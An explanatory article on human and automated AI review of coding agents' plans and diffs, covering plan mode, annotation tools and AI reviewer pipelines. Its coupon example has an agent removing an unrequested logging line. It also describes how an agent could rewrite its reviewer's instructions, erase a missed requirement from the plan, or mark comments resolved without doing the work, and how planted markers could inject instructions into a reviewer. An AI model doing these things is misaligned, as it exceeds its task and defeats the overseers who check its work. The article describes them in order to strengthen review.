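# Human review of AI-generated plans and code, and the choice between annotation and automated AI review

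## Code review before and after coding agents

In code review, someone examines a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. For most of the history of the practice, one programmer wrote the change and another read it. Now coding agents also write whole changes. A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, reading and editing files and running commands and tests until it has finished a task. Some developers read the agent's work themselves and mark it up, while others leave much or all of the reading to a second AI system.

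### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and a customer who spent exactly $50 complains about a delivery charge. A programmer looks through the shop's code and finds the cause: the code waives the fee when the total is greater than 50, and an order of exactly 50 falls just outside. The programmer does not correct the team's shared copy directly. They make a branch, which is a separate line of work that leaves the shared copy alone, and fix the comparison there. Software that tracks versions of the code can then list what changed. This listing is a diff:

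```diff
- if order_total > 50:
+ if order_total >= 50:
      delivery_fee = 0
```

The minus sign marks a line the change removes, and the plus sign marks a line it adds. The third line is unchanged and is included for context.

A careful programmer also writes an automated test, a short piece of code that runs the program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. This test would create an order of exactly $50 and fail unless the fee is zero. The team runs its older tests too, in case the fix broke something that used to work. Tests only cover the cases somebody thought of, so this bug could go unnoticed for years if nobody had tried a $50 order.

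Next the programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the branch's changes into the shared code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it collects the description, discussion, test results and diff in one place, where colleagues can comment on specific lines. A colleague might ask whether the $50 includes tax, and the programmer answers or uploads an edited version of the change. A team can also make some of the automated checks compulsory, so that a failure blocks the change, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains. Once the reviewers are satisfied and the required checks pass, someone merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared code and to the next version of the shop.

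### From inspections to pull requests

Code review was originally much more laborious. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described the procedure IBM had been using. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, met with the program's designer, coder and tester after each had studied the material alone. One of them, usually the coder, paraphrased the design aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the others looked for errors. They recorded the errors and left the solutions for later. Sessions lasted at most two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. A complete inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours.

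Fagan justified the expense of inspections with results from a 4,439-statement program at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 82 percent of all the errors discovered in the program, and none turned up in its first six months of use. The project took 46.5 programmer-days against a forecast of 62. This was one small program by two programmers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The more durable idea was to inspect the design before anyone wrote the code. According to Fagan, fixing an error at that stage cost 10 to 100 times less than fixing it in the last half of the process.

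Few teams copied the full procedure. The programmer Kent Beck writes in *Party of One for Code Review!* that "hardly anyone actually did it", and remembers the working version as asking a colleague for a quick look before the merge. According to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), most large open-source projects reviewed changes by email until the late 2000s. Dedicated tools then put the diff and the discussion on one screen, and the same development led to the pull request.

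The study analyzed about nine million changes reviewed at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours. More than 80 percent of changes needed at most one round of corrections. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. Such a light process depends on small changes and an author who is available to answer questions, and coding agents make both harder to maintain.

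### What review is for

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) is the best-known study of why programmers review code. Bacchelli and Bird studied review at Microsoft by watching 17 developers at work, surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorting 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for review, and 44 percent of the programmers ranked it first. Cleaner code came next, followed by better solutions to the same problem, the spread of knowledge, awareness of what teammates were changing, and shared ownership of the code.

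The comments did not match the ranking. The largest group, 29 percent, proposed improvements unrelated to correctness, such as removing unused code or making a passage easier to read. The second largest was questions and answers about the purpose of the change. Defects came fourth, at 14 percent. Of those 78 comments, 65 were about logic, mostly simple mistakes such as a wrong condition. Only six were about a high-level problem and five about security.

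*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) concluded from Microsoft's experience that reviews often miss the functional problems that should block a change. It reported that about 15 percent of review comments pointed to a possible defect. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that this percentage doesn't measure how many of the bugs reviewers found, which seems right. A reviewer who leaves twenty comments, three of them about bugs, may have caught every bug in the change or only a tenth of them. The Microsoft counts are therefore good evidence about what reviewers write, but weak evidence about recall, the share of the real problems that a reviewer finds.

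Google has always valued code review more for making code understandable than for finding bugs. One of its earliest employees, who introduced review there, told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. A second aim was to have more than one person know each part of the code, so that the company would retain that knowledge. When the researchers surveyed 44 engineers about a change they had recently submitted, all agreed that review at Google was valuable, but only two said that the reviewers' comments had found a bug. Google's book on its engineering practice also ranks comprehensible code above correct code among the benefits of review. Someone with a qualification in the programming language must separately confirm that each change follows the accepted style.

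Bacchelli and Bird also found that the hardest part of review was understanding the reason for the change. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and 91 percent said that unfamiliar files took them longer. Reviewers who knew the files made deeper comments and found subtler problems. When the written description was not enough, reviewers emailed the author or, between 20 and 40 percent of the time, talked to the author in person.

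### A change without a human author

Suppose the shop's programmer hands the complaint to a coding agent. The language model inside the agent requests a search of the code for the delivery fee, and the surrounding software runs the search and returns the result to the model. The agent might then open a file and edit a line. It runs the tests, and if one fails, it uses the error message to try again. According to Monperrus in *The End of Code Review* (2026), the model supplies the language understanding and the code, and the tools give it information about the actual state of the program. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or meets another stopping condition.

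What comes back might be this:

```diff
- if order_total > 50:
+ if order_total - discount >= 50:
      delivery_fee = 0
```

The $50 order now ships free, and the tests pass. But a customer with a $55 order and a $10 coupon, who used to get free delivery, will now pay for it. The programmer didn't ask for this change, which may be a sensible reading of the shop's policy or a mistake that will annoy thousands of customers.

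If a colleague had written the line, a reviewer could ask why it was there. The colleague might say that the finance department wanted it, or might look again and admit a mistake. When an agent writes the line, the programmer can explain what they asked for but not why the agent wrote that line. The reviewer can ask the agent and will get a fluent answer, but the model composes it from the code and whatever record of the session survives, so it may not match what actually produced the line. The reviewer also can't treat the answer as an authority on what the shop wants.

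*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found this complaint throughout a large sample of blog posts and Reddit threads by working developers. The paper calls it opacity, or lost intent, and identifies three effects that developers describe. Review is slower because reviewers have to reconstruct the code's purpose before they can check anything. It catches less, even when reviewers try hard, because they have no firm statement of intent to judge the code against. It also becomes dispiriting. Agarwal and colleagues note that these are developers' opinions, not measurements. The opinions fit older findings from Microsoft, where the reason for a change was already the hardest thing to understand, even though the author was often close enough to visit.

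Coding agents also change the role of review in teaching. The programmer and blogger Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, argues that review is mainly for passing a team's habits to newcomers and letting newcomers challenge those habits. A colleague who hears about a mistake learns from it, so the reviewer can gradually stop looking for it. Glyph holds that a language model does not learn this way, and that a reviewer who spots a recurring error in its code should write an automated test for it. Teams can also put corrections in a file of standing instructions for the agent, though Glyph doubts this will work.

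### Where a person can step in

A person can intervene at three points before an agent's change reaches the shared code. The earliest is the plan, the agent's description of what it intends to change. Some agents have a plan mode, in which they explore the code, propose a plan and wait for approval before editing. In the shop's case, the plan might contain the sentence "compare the total after discounts with 50". A programmer who notices the words "after discounts" can strike them out before the agent writes the unwanted line.

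This is close to Fagan's inspection of designs, but his ratio for rework probably does not carry over. He counted the hours programmers spent on rework, and an agent can often redo a small change in minutes. Today, reviewing the plan mainly saves the reader's attention, since a page of plan takes less effort to read than several hundred lines of code. A plan is also only a statement of intention, so the code might still subtract the discount even if the plan did not mention it.

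The second point is the local diff, which is the set of changes on the developer's own machine. Authors checked their own diffs long before agents existed; at Google, previewing the diff was a standard step before sending a change to reviewers. At this stage the developer still remembers the request clearly, can run the program, and can send the agent back to work without involving anyone else. The developer can correct a plan or a diff with annotations, which are comments, deletions or replacements attached to an exact passage or line. An annotation tool displays the text, collects the annotations and returns them to the agent.

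The pull request is the last point for review. Colleagues see the change for the first time, the automated checks run, and many teams add automated AI review, in which a language model reads the change and posts findings without a person directing each step. A pull request can bring in more reviewers than the earlier points, but they tend to know less about what the developer asked for. Unless the description mentions discounts, a colleague may assume the subtraction was part of the request.

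### Who counts as a reviewer

In author-side review, the developer who ran the agent checks the result, usually before anyone else sees it. In same-agent review, the agent that wrote the code also reviews it. In independent review, the reviewer is a person or system that had no part in producing the change. An AI reviewer can be independent in this sense, but one built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may well share its blind spots. Monperrus, who wants independent agents to do most reviewing, lists such correlated failures among the questions that still need research.

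Author-side review is hard to classify when an agent writes the code, because the developer requested the code but did not write it. In public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Agents' changes get less independent review than people's if that developer counts as the author, and more if the developer counts as an independent reader. Beck takes the first view and, working alone with an agent, has no colleague to act as the second reviewer.

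Monperrus argues that an agent's approval is enough for most routine changes, and that people should review only risky changes, new architecture, and code for which a named person is legally accountable. Developers who disagree want to read the plan and the diff themselves, because they doubt that a machine can tell what they meant and they expect to have to maintain the code.

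## How developers annotate an agent's plans and code

The first text a developer can annotate is the plan, which many agents write in plan mode.

### What plan mode does

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher found that plan mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is mostly a short set of instructions that Claude Code adds to the model's prompt. These tell the model to change nothing except the plan, which is a markdown file (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists). They also suggest an order of work: study the code and question the user, design an approach, check it against the request, then write a plan that is quick to scan but detailed enough to carry out. Reminders repeat the ban on editing as the session continues.

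The editing tools remain available in plan mode, and the model apparently uses one of them to write the plan. It then calls another tool to leave plan mode, and Claude Code reads the plan file from disk and asks the user for approval. Ronacher found nothing else that kept the model from editing, and concluded that a developer could get similar behavior, without the approval screen, by pasting similar instructions into an ordinary session.

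Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as of September 2026, describes a stricter limit. Claude Code blocks edits to the project until the user approves the plan, unless the user started the session in a way that lets Claude skip permission checks. The two accounts may differ because Ronacher usually grants Claude every permission, or because Anthropic tightened the mode after Ronacher's account.

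Such barriers can be incomplete. xAI's coding agent rejects edits to any file but the plan, but xAI's *Plan Mode* warns that the agent can still write to files through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The barrier also doesn't cover subagents, helpers that the main agent starts. Before approving a plan, a cautious developer can check that the local diff is still empty.

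A user can approve a plan in Claude Code in two ways. They can ask to see each edit before it happens, or let Claude work without asking while a second AI model screens its actions. With the second option, the user may read nothing more until the diff is finished, so the plan can be the only checkpoint for a long stretch of work. Instead of approving the plan, the user can also keep planning and tell Claude what to change.

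### Marking up a plan

Plannotator, a free open-source annotation tool, lets developers select the sentences they want changed in a long plan, so they don't have to explain in the chat which sentence each change concerns. It relies on a hook, a setting that makes the agent's software run another program when a certain event occurs, in this case Claude's request to leave plan mode. Plannotator's hook configuration for Claude Code lets Claude wait up to four days (345,600 seconds) for the developer's answer.

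The hook passes the plan to Plannotator, which starts a web server on the developer's computer and opens the plan in a browser. The developer can select a passage and mark it for deletion, comment on it, or apply a ready-made label such as "Needs tests" or "Out of scope". To replace a passage, the developer writes the new wording in a comment. The developer can also comment on the plan as a whole and attach a screenshot or sketch to any annotation.

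If the developer approves the plan, Claude starts work. Otherwise the developer sends the annotations, and Plannotator refuses Claude's request to leave plan mode and returns the annotations as structured text. Claude revises the plan and repeats the request, which triggers the hook again and opens the new version in the browser.

Claude Code doesn't accept comments along with an approval, so a developer who likes the plan but has one small comment must either reject the plan or lose the comment. Plannotator displays a warning before the comment is lost. OpenCode, another coding agent, accepts comments with an approval.

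When an agent revises a plan, the developer can go straight to the changes. Plannotator saves every version of a plan, as backnotprop explains in *Plan Diff*, a post on the tool's blog. It marks additions in green, deletions in red and modified lines in yellow. It treats plans with the same heading and date as versions of one plan, so the comparison could fail if an agent renames its plan halfway through.

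The hook works differently with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which doesn't make a separate request to leave plan mode. Plannotator waits for Codex to finish its turn, then searches the session record for the latest plan and opens it. If the developer sends annotations, Codex continues the same turn. The browser page reopens only if the plan has changed.

### The same cycle with a text editor

Developers can also do all this without a special tool. Boris Tane's *How I Use Claude Code* (2026) describes a method that needs only markdown files and a text editor. Tane had by then used Claude Code as a main development tool for about nine months.

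Tane first asks Claude to study the relevant code in depth and write a report in `research.md`. According to Tane, Claude skims unless the prompt includes words such as "deeply". Tane reads the report before any planning starts, because a plan based on a misunderstanding will be wrong. In Tane's experience, the worst errors are changes that work by themselves but damage the system around them, such as a function that ignores an existing cache or duplicates code from elsewhere.

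Claude then writes `plan.md`, which explains the approach, the files it will change and the main trade-offs, and includes snippets of the code it plans to write. Tane opens the file and types notes into it. A note might be just "not optional" beside a parameter Claude had marked as optional, or a paragraph about a business rule. In one example, Tane rejects a whole section on caching, and in another, tells Claude to drop some retry logic because a different part of the system already retries failed jobs.

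Next, Tane asks Claude to address all the notes and update the document, but "don't implement yet". Without that instruction, Tane says, Claude starts coding as soon as it considers the plan good enough. Tane repeats this cycle one to six times, then asks for a detailed to-do list before telling Claude to implement everything, tick off each task and keep running the type checker, a program that finds mismatched kinds of data. Corrections at this stage can be as short as "wider". When something goes badly wrong, Tane discards the changes and asks for something smaller instead of patching them.

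Tane has a low opinion of the built-in plan mode and prefers a file because it gives more control. Notes in a file can be placed exactly where the problem is, and the whole plan stays in one place, whereas decisions made in chat are scattered through a long conversation. The file also stays intact when a session grows too long for the model to take in and Claude Code condenses the earlier parts, so Claude can read `plan.md` again. Ronacher also works from a shared markdown file and feels more in control with a document that is easy to see and edit.

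Anthropic has since answered part of this complaint. *Choose a permission mode* says that a keyboard shortcut now opens the proposed plan in the user's own text editor. Plan mode also has the advantage that it normally blocks edits, whereas Tane's method depends on the model obeying a three-word instruction. And when Claude rewrites an annotated file, the notes may disappear, so a developer who doesn't compare the versions could miss that Claude ignored one.

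### One change, from plan to feedback

Suppose the online shop wants its discount coupons to expire. The agent proposes this plan:

```markdown
# Plan: expiring coupons

1. Give every coupon an expiry date, 30 days after issue.
2. Reject expired coupons at checkout.
3. Delete expired coupons from the database every night.
4. Test a valid coupon and an expired one.
```

The developer makes three annotations:

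| Passage | Annotation |
|---|---|
| "30 days" | Replace with "90 days". |
| "Reject expired coupons at checkout." | Comment: tell the customer when the coupon expired. Support gets this question every day. |
| The whole of step 3 | Delete. Support needs to look up old coupons. |

The agent could hardly have learned any of this from the code. It revises the plan, and the annotation tool compares the new version with the old one:

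```diff
- 1. Give every coupon an expiry date, 30 days after issue.
+ 1. Give every coupon an expiry date, 90 days after issue.
- 2. Reject expired coupons at checkout.
+ 2. Reject expired coupons at checkout and show the expiry date.
- 3. Delete expired coupons from the database every night.
- 4. Test a valid coupon and an expired one.
+ 3. Test a valid coupon and an expired one.
```

The developer approves. A few minutes later the agent has finished and the tests pass. Part of the diff, in the file `shop/checkout.py`, looks like this:

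```diff
@@ -20,3 +20,4 @@
  def apply_coupon(order, coupon, today):
-     log_use(coupon, order)
+     if today > coupon.expires_on:
+         raise CouponError("Invalid coupon")
      order.total -= coupon.amount
```

The code rejects expired coupons, but the message doesn't give the expiry date. The agent has also removed a line that recorded each use of a coupon, which nobody asked it to do. The tests check only whether the shop accepts or rejects a coupon, so they miss both problems.

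A comment on these lines has to record the file, the line number and the side of the diff, because the same line number can refer to different code in each version. The top line of the diff shows that the passage starts at line 20 in both versions and grows from three lines to four. Line 21 is the logging call in the old version, and the expiry check in the new version, where the logging call is missing.

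Plannotator records all three, as backnotprop describes in *Local Diff Review for Coding Agents*. The developer clicks a line number, or drags across several, and types a comment. There is also a box for suggested code. When the developer submits the review, the tool groups the comments by file and sorts them by line. In that format, the agent would receive this:

```markdown
# Code Review Feedback

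## shop/checkout.py

### Line 21 (old)
Keep this line. Marketing counts coupon use from this log.
Run it after the expiry check.

### Line 22 (new)
The approved plan says to show the expiry date.

**Suggested code:**

raise CouponError(f"This coupon expired on {coupon.expires_on}")
```

The developer opens the review by typing a command in the Claude Code session. The command runs Plannotator and waits for the developer to submit the review. Plannotator then prints the text above, and Claude Code adds it to the conversation, followed by an instruction to address the feedback. The model can misinterpret a comment in the review, just as it can any other request.

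Line numbers also go out of date while the agent works. When it restores the logging call, everything below moves down by one line, so a comment left on line 80 now belongs on line 81. To handle this, diffx, a similar browser tool, includes the line's text with each comment, so the agent can search for the text if the number is wrong. Orca's *Annotate AI Diff* describes comments that move with their line when the diff shifts.

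### How the tools differ

Plannotator is one of several small tools for this job. Another, tuicr, runs in the terminal, where many developers already run their agents, and shows every changed file in one continuous scroll. The message it prepares for an agent starts with a request to address the comments, followed by a numbered list of them, each with a location such as `src/auth.rs:42`, or `src/auth.rs:50-55` for a range of lines. The developer copies the message into the agent's session or passes it to another program. The developer can also post the same comments to a pull request on GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket for colleagues to see.

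revdiff also runs in the terminal and opens on top of the agent's session. When the developer quits, it prints the annotations for the agent to read and saves a copy in case the agent fails to pick them up. A separate add-on opens Claude's plans in the same viewer. In April 2026, revdiff's instructions said that Codex had no hook system, so developers had to open a Codex plan by typing a command. Plannotator now uses an experimental Codex hook to do this automatically.

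Crit focuses more on what happens after the feedback. The developer's comments on a plan or diff stay on the page while the agent makes its changes. The agent then runs a command to start the next round, and Crit reloads the files with the old comments in place. *Nobody Reviews Their Agent's Code*, an outside developer's review of Crit when it was four weeks old, describes this as its distinguishing feature because the reader can check whether the agent dealt with each comment. In *Show HN*, an announcement on the forum Hacker News, Crit's maker, tomasz-tomczyk, says the agent can also reply. In the coupon example, the developer would see the comment about the missing log beside the new code, and could keep the discussion open if the agent had put the logging call in the wrong place.

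Other tools track unresolved comments. With diffx, the agent marks each comment as resolved after making the change. redliner blocks approval of a plan until all its comments are resolved. These features keep people from forgetting comments, but a resolved mark from the agent shows only that the agent claims to have done the work. A developer who trusts the mark without checking the change is letting the agent review its own code.

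| Tool | Where it runs | What it sends or saves for the agent | Findings from AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plannotator | Browser page from a server on the developer's computer | Markdown grouped by file, with lines, comments and suggested code | Built-in review agents; other programs can post findings too |
| Crit | Browser page from a server on the developer's computer | Comments in a file in the project folder, which stay open across rounds | Not among the features in the early review |
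| revdiff | Terminal | Structured annotations, printed when the developer quits | The instructions describe a person's annotations |
| tuicr | Terminal | Numbered list with files and lines | Agents and scripts can add comments to a saved review |

The last column matters because an annotation tool can also include automated AI review. Plannotator's *Code review for the modern era* describes the manual viewer as the core and the AI features as an optional layer. A developer can start one or more review agents, whose findings appear on the diff with a severity and a reason. Automated checks and security scanners can also post findings there, and Plannotator labels each finding with its source. The developer reads the findings beside the code before deciding what to do.

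tuicr offers a more basic version of the same thing. A script or agent adds comments to a saved review, and the open window checks for new ones every second by default. With revdiff, a developer could at least open an AI reviewer's report as a text file and annotate that.

Plannotator can also turn manual review into automated review. It saves every annotation, and the developer can ask an agent to search that history for repeated complaints and write them up as instructions for a custom AI reviewer. In the shop, a developer who has restored deleted logging calls five times might be able to leave that check to the custom reviewer.

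Plannotator keeps its review data on the developer's computer by default, and Crit and diffx also run local servers. This is only partly reassuring for companies with secret code, because the annotations still go to the coding agent and, if the agent uses a model on someone else's servers, to those servers too.

### Commenting without a separate tool

The large vendors have copied much of this or developed it independently. Claude Code's VS Code extension opens plans as documents in which the user can write inline comments, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. Anthropic's *Desktop application* explains that users can also comment on lines of a diff and submit all their comments together. Claude then makes the changes and shows a new diff. Users can click "Review code" to have Claude add its own comments in the same view, limited to serious problems such as definite logic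 errors and security vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's Codex app works much the same way for diffs. OpenAI's *Review* recommends finishing the line comments and then sending a message that states the intention, such as a request to keep the changes small. The review pane shows the developer's uncommitted edits as well as the agent's. It also lets the developer keep one part of a change and undo another, which is sometimes quicker than writing a comment. Findings from Codex's own review command appear in the same pane.

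xAI's agent lets the user comment on a line or a range of lines in a plan before approving it or requesting changes. Google's development platform Antigravity lets users comment on plans and also on screenshots and other products of the agent's work, and the agent takes the comments into account without stopping.

In Cursor, an AI code editor, users revise a plan through chat or by editing the markdown file, according to Cursor's *Plan Mode*. In a forum post, *Inline Comments in Plan Mode (like in Google's Antigravity)*, one user said this was tedious for long plans and asked for inline comments. The user described copying passages back into the chat to fix a few lines, and said they often went to Antigravity to work on plans for that reason.

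A developer who uses only Claude Code or Codex may therefore not need a separate tool to comment on a diff. The independent tools still suit people who switch between agents and want the same review screen for all of them. They also suit people who want findings from several AI reviewers in one place.

### Plans that are too long to read

An agent can write a ten-page plan as easily as a ten-line one. If the developer skims the plan before approving it, the plan adds a step to the work but provides little checking. Plannotator's version comparison helps in later rounds, but somebody still has to read the first version in full. The comparison can also mislead, because a change to step 2 might make step 6 wrong, and step 6 won't be highlighted if its text hasn't changed.

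A better remedy is to write less. Plannotator's guide to planning with coding agents (2026) recommends that a plan cover the intended result, the limits, the risky decisions and the evidence that will show the work is done. It advises putting the choices a person might want to change near the top and letting the agent settle routine edits. For small, familiar changes that are easy to undo, Plannotator considers one quick plan enough. xAI advises skipping plan mode for obvious bug fixes, renaming and formatting.

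Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* includes a sample plan that a person can read in a minute. It lists three files, three steps, a warning about one rate limit on calls to another system, and the test and screenshot that will prove the feature works.

But the same lesson recommends revising the plan until someone who never saw the conversation could build the feature from it alone, which would take many more lines for a complicated feature. Tane also wants the plan to include the actual code snippets, so that implementation becomes mechanical. More detail leaves the agent fewer chances to guess wrong, but it also gives the developer more to read. Past a certain point, the developer reads most of the code twice, first in the plan and then in the diff.

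The shorter kind of plan seems the better default. The three corrections in the coupon example were all about what the shop wanted, and a developer could have made them on a plan without code. Snippets are worth including when the exact form matters, for instance when other programs depend on a function's name. Tane's notes include several corrections of this kind.

### Code that departs from the plan

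Even a carefully annotated plan doesn't guarantee matching code. Tane had to correct Claude for failing to write a particular function and for building a settings page in the wrong application.

An agent may have good reason to depart from the plan, such as discovering that a function the plan relies on doesn't exist, or that the shop already stores expiry dates somewhere else. The Plannotator guide suggests that the agent keep notes of what it discovers and where it departs from the plan. If a discovery calls for a decision that is easy to reverse, the agent should choose the cautious option, such as preserving existing behavior, and record it. It should stop and ask if the decision would change what the product does or who can access data, or if it couldn't be undone. After a major change, the developer reviews the revised plan.

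Anthropic's lesson proposes a more formal record, in which the team saves the approved plan in the project as `plan.md` and whoever reviews the pull request compares the diff with it. A commit (a saved set of changes) that departs from the plan must also update the file, and a hook can enforce this.

Updating the plan to match the code can hide a missed requirement. An agent that omitted the expiry date from the code could also delete that requirement from `plan.md`, and the final plan and code would then agree. The reviewer needs to compare the diff with the version of the plan that a person approved, which version control keeps, or at least read the changes to the plan as carefully as the changes to the code.

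Notes from the agent have a similar limit, because they record only the departures from the plan that it notices. In the coupon example, the agent might well report that it had simplified the error message, but it would be less likely to report the deleted logging call if it had treated the line as clutter. The plan didn't mention logging either, so a strict comparison of plan and code might also miss the deletion. The developer found the problem by reading the diff and knowing what the log was for. Plannotator's guide tells developers to inspect the diff even after thorough planning.

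### Whether editing a plan improves the code

Developers and vendors offer testimonials as evidence for editing plans. Tane reports "significantly better results" than from going straight to code, and says that three rounds of notes can make a generic plan fit the existing system. Jai Smith, announcing plan mode on Cursor's blog, also reports a significant improvement in the generated code, though this is a vendor describing its own feature. On Hacker News, a Crit user reported reviewing five to ten plans a day for several weeks, which is good evidence that the habit is practical for one person but doesn't show how it affects the quality of the code.

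It is also hard to tell from this kind of testimony which part of a method helped. Tane's method includes a research report, a written plan, a person's corrections and a to-do list. The research alone might account for much of the benefit, or the agent might do better because it wrote a plan, whether or not anyone edited it. Developers probably also plan carefully for different tasks from the ones they hand over in a single sentence, so comparing the finished work would not be fair.

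The closest thing to large-scale data is Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, summarized in the Plannotator guide. People made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about execution. Users who knew the task's subject well tended to have more successful sessions. This fits the idea that people contribute most by supplying knowledge the agent lacks. But knowledgeable users may also write clearer requests, choose more suitable tasks and spot more mistakes in the finished code, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of editing a plan.

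An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would give the same agent the same tasks, each with some requirements that only the developer knows. In one group, the agent would start coding immediately. In a second, it would follow its own unedited plan, and in a third, a developer would correct the plan before the agent started coding. In a fourth, there would be no plan, and the developer would spend the same amount of time commenting on the diff as the third group spent correcting the plan. Judges who didn't know which method had produced each result would check it against all the requirements.

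The group that comments only on the diff would provide the most useful comparison, because it would show whether telling the agent that coupons last 90 days helps more before it writes the code than afterwards. Few people doubt that telling it helps. The timing probably makes little difference for a change this small, since the agent could correct the number in seconds. It should matter more when later work depends on a wrong assumption, as in Tane's example of an agent that builds on a mistake for 15 minutes and leaves a chain of changes to undo.

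Teams could gather some evidence about plan editing from their own work. Anthropic's lesson suggests measuring how many changes the team merges after the agent's first attempt, how many rounds of rework each change needs, and how often the final diff still matches the plan. To judge plan editing from those figures, a team would also need to leave the agent's plan unedited for some comparable changes.

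## How automated AI reviewers work

The simplest automated reviewer gives a language model the diff and asks it to find bugs. Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, tried this on its own code before building something more elaborate. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the model made many vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist, and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Much of the design of current reviewers is meant to keep such comments from reaching developers.

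### What starts a review

Most reviews start when a developer or an agent opens a pull request. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* lists three settings: review once when the pull request opens, review again after every push (an upload of new commits), or wait until someone writes "@claude review" in a comment. Anthropic charges for each run, so a pull request that needs six rounds of corrections can cost about seven times as much to review after every push as to review once.

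By default, GitHub's Copilot code review runs only when someone requests it. Owners can make it automatic for a whole repository (a project's stored code and history). Since August 2026, automatic reviews have also covered pull requests from bots, including GitHub's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026).

Cloudflare's system also assigns more reviewers to larger or security-related changes. A change of up to 10 lines gets one general reviewer and a coordinator, and a change of up to 100 lines gets a few more reviewers. Larger changes, and changes of any size to files whose paths suggest security, such as `auth/`, get up to seven specialists. In spring 2026, the smallest reviews cost Cloudflare an average of $0.20 and full reviews an average of $1.68.

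The size of a change is only a rough guide to its risk. The agent that subtracted discounts in the shop's delivery rule changed a single line, so its work would get the smallest review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication. Under Cloudflare's rules, a change like that gets the full review only if the file's path indicates the risk.

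### What the reviewer reads

Before the model receives the code, the software filters out files that rarely need comments. Cloudflare removes compressed code, files that other programs generated, and lock files, which record the exact versions of outside packages. It keeps database migrations, the scripts that alter a database's structure, even when a tool has marked them as generated. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot also skips some dependency files, including `package.json`, which lists a JavaScript project's outside packages. If an agent adds an outdated or malicious package there, some other check has to catch it.

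An automated reviewer usually needs more than the diff. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 as a reviewer with only the diff, and again with the ability to search the repository and run code. With that ability, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. In the coupon example, a reviewer that could search the repository might find the marketing report that depends on the deleted logging call.

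Some of what a reviewer needs isn't in the code. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) reports that Uber's in-house AI reviewer of the same name had no access to earlier pull requests, database structures or technical documents, and that it was much better at catching bugs than at judging a design. Teams can supply some of the missing context in instruction files. A `REVIEW.md` file for Anthropic's product, for example, might require a test for every new entry point to a web service, or instruct the agents to ignore generated code. LinkedIn built its own platform partly because generic models kept missing its conventions, according to InfoQ's *AI Code Review at Scale* (2026).

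Copilot reads these instruction files from the branch under review, which GitHub presents as a convenient way to test new instructions. This also means that an agent could rewrite its reviewer's instructions in the same pull request as the code, so a person should read any change to them. Cloudflare's software strips its internal markers from the description of a change, because an author could imitate them to slip instructions to the coordinator.

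### How it looks for problems

Cloudflare uses separate agents to review security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases and compliance with company rules. Each agent has a list of things to report and a list of things to ignore. The security agent, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found the list of things to ignore more valuable, because without it developers received so many speculative warnings that they would soon have stopped reading them. Anthropic also gives each agent a different class of problem, and in 2025 Uber's uReview had separate assistants for bugs, the company's coding conventions and security.

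GitHub Copilot now has several reviewers read the same change independently. A model's output varies from run to run, so one reviewer may find a bug that another misses, and models from different companies may differ more. GitHub tested this on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2 percent of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3 percent for the best single-model setup, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). GitHub used the same benchmark to develop the product, so the gain could be smaller on other code.

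A team can build a basic reviewer in about an afternoon, but deciding which of its findings to post takes longer. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* describes how to install Codex on the server that runs the team's tests, give it a review prompt and require the findings in a fixed format. A short script then posts each finding as a comment on the relevant line.

### How it checks and filters the findings

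At Cloudflare, the coordinator runs on the most capable model. It merges duplicate findings, then drops speculation, nitpicks and anything that contradicts the project's conventions. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code. Anthropic's product has a similar step that checks each finding against what the code does, then ranks the remaining findings by severity.

uReview relied more on scores. A second prompt rated the system's confidence in each comment, and the software discarded comments below a threshold that depended on the assistant, the programming language and the type of problem. It then merged similar comments and suppressed whole categories that engineers had disliked in the past. Roy Choudhary and colleagues name minor logging changes among the subjects that engineers consistently rated poorly. A filter trained on such ratings could easily have hidden the deleted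 coupon log.

Copilot's cheapest tier, Lite, runs four reviewers and posts a comment only when enough of them report the same problem. This removes many one-off mistakes, but it also removes real bugs that only one reviewer found. The Balanced tier uses three reviewers and the Max tier uses eight, and both add another AI reviewer to check the findings. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash when a product was missing. The checker found that a separate file already handled missing products, so Copilot dropped the warning.

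No amount of checking against the code would settle the shop's discount question, unless somebody had written the policy down.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a reviewer and its filters work. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real problems, and recall is the share of the real problems that the reviewer finds.

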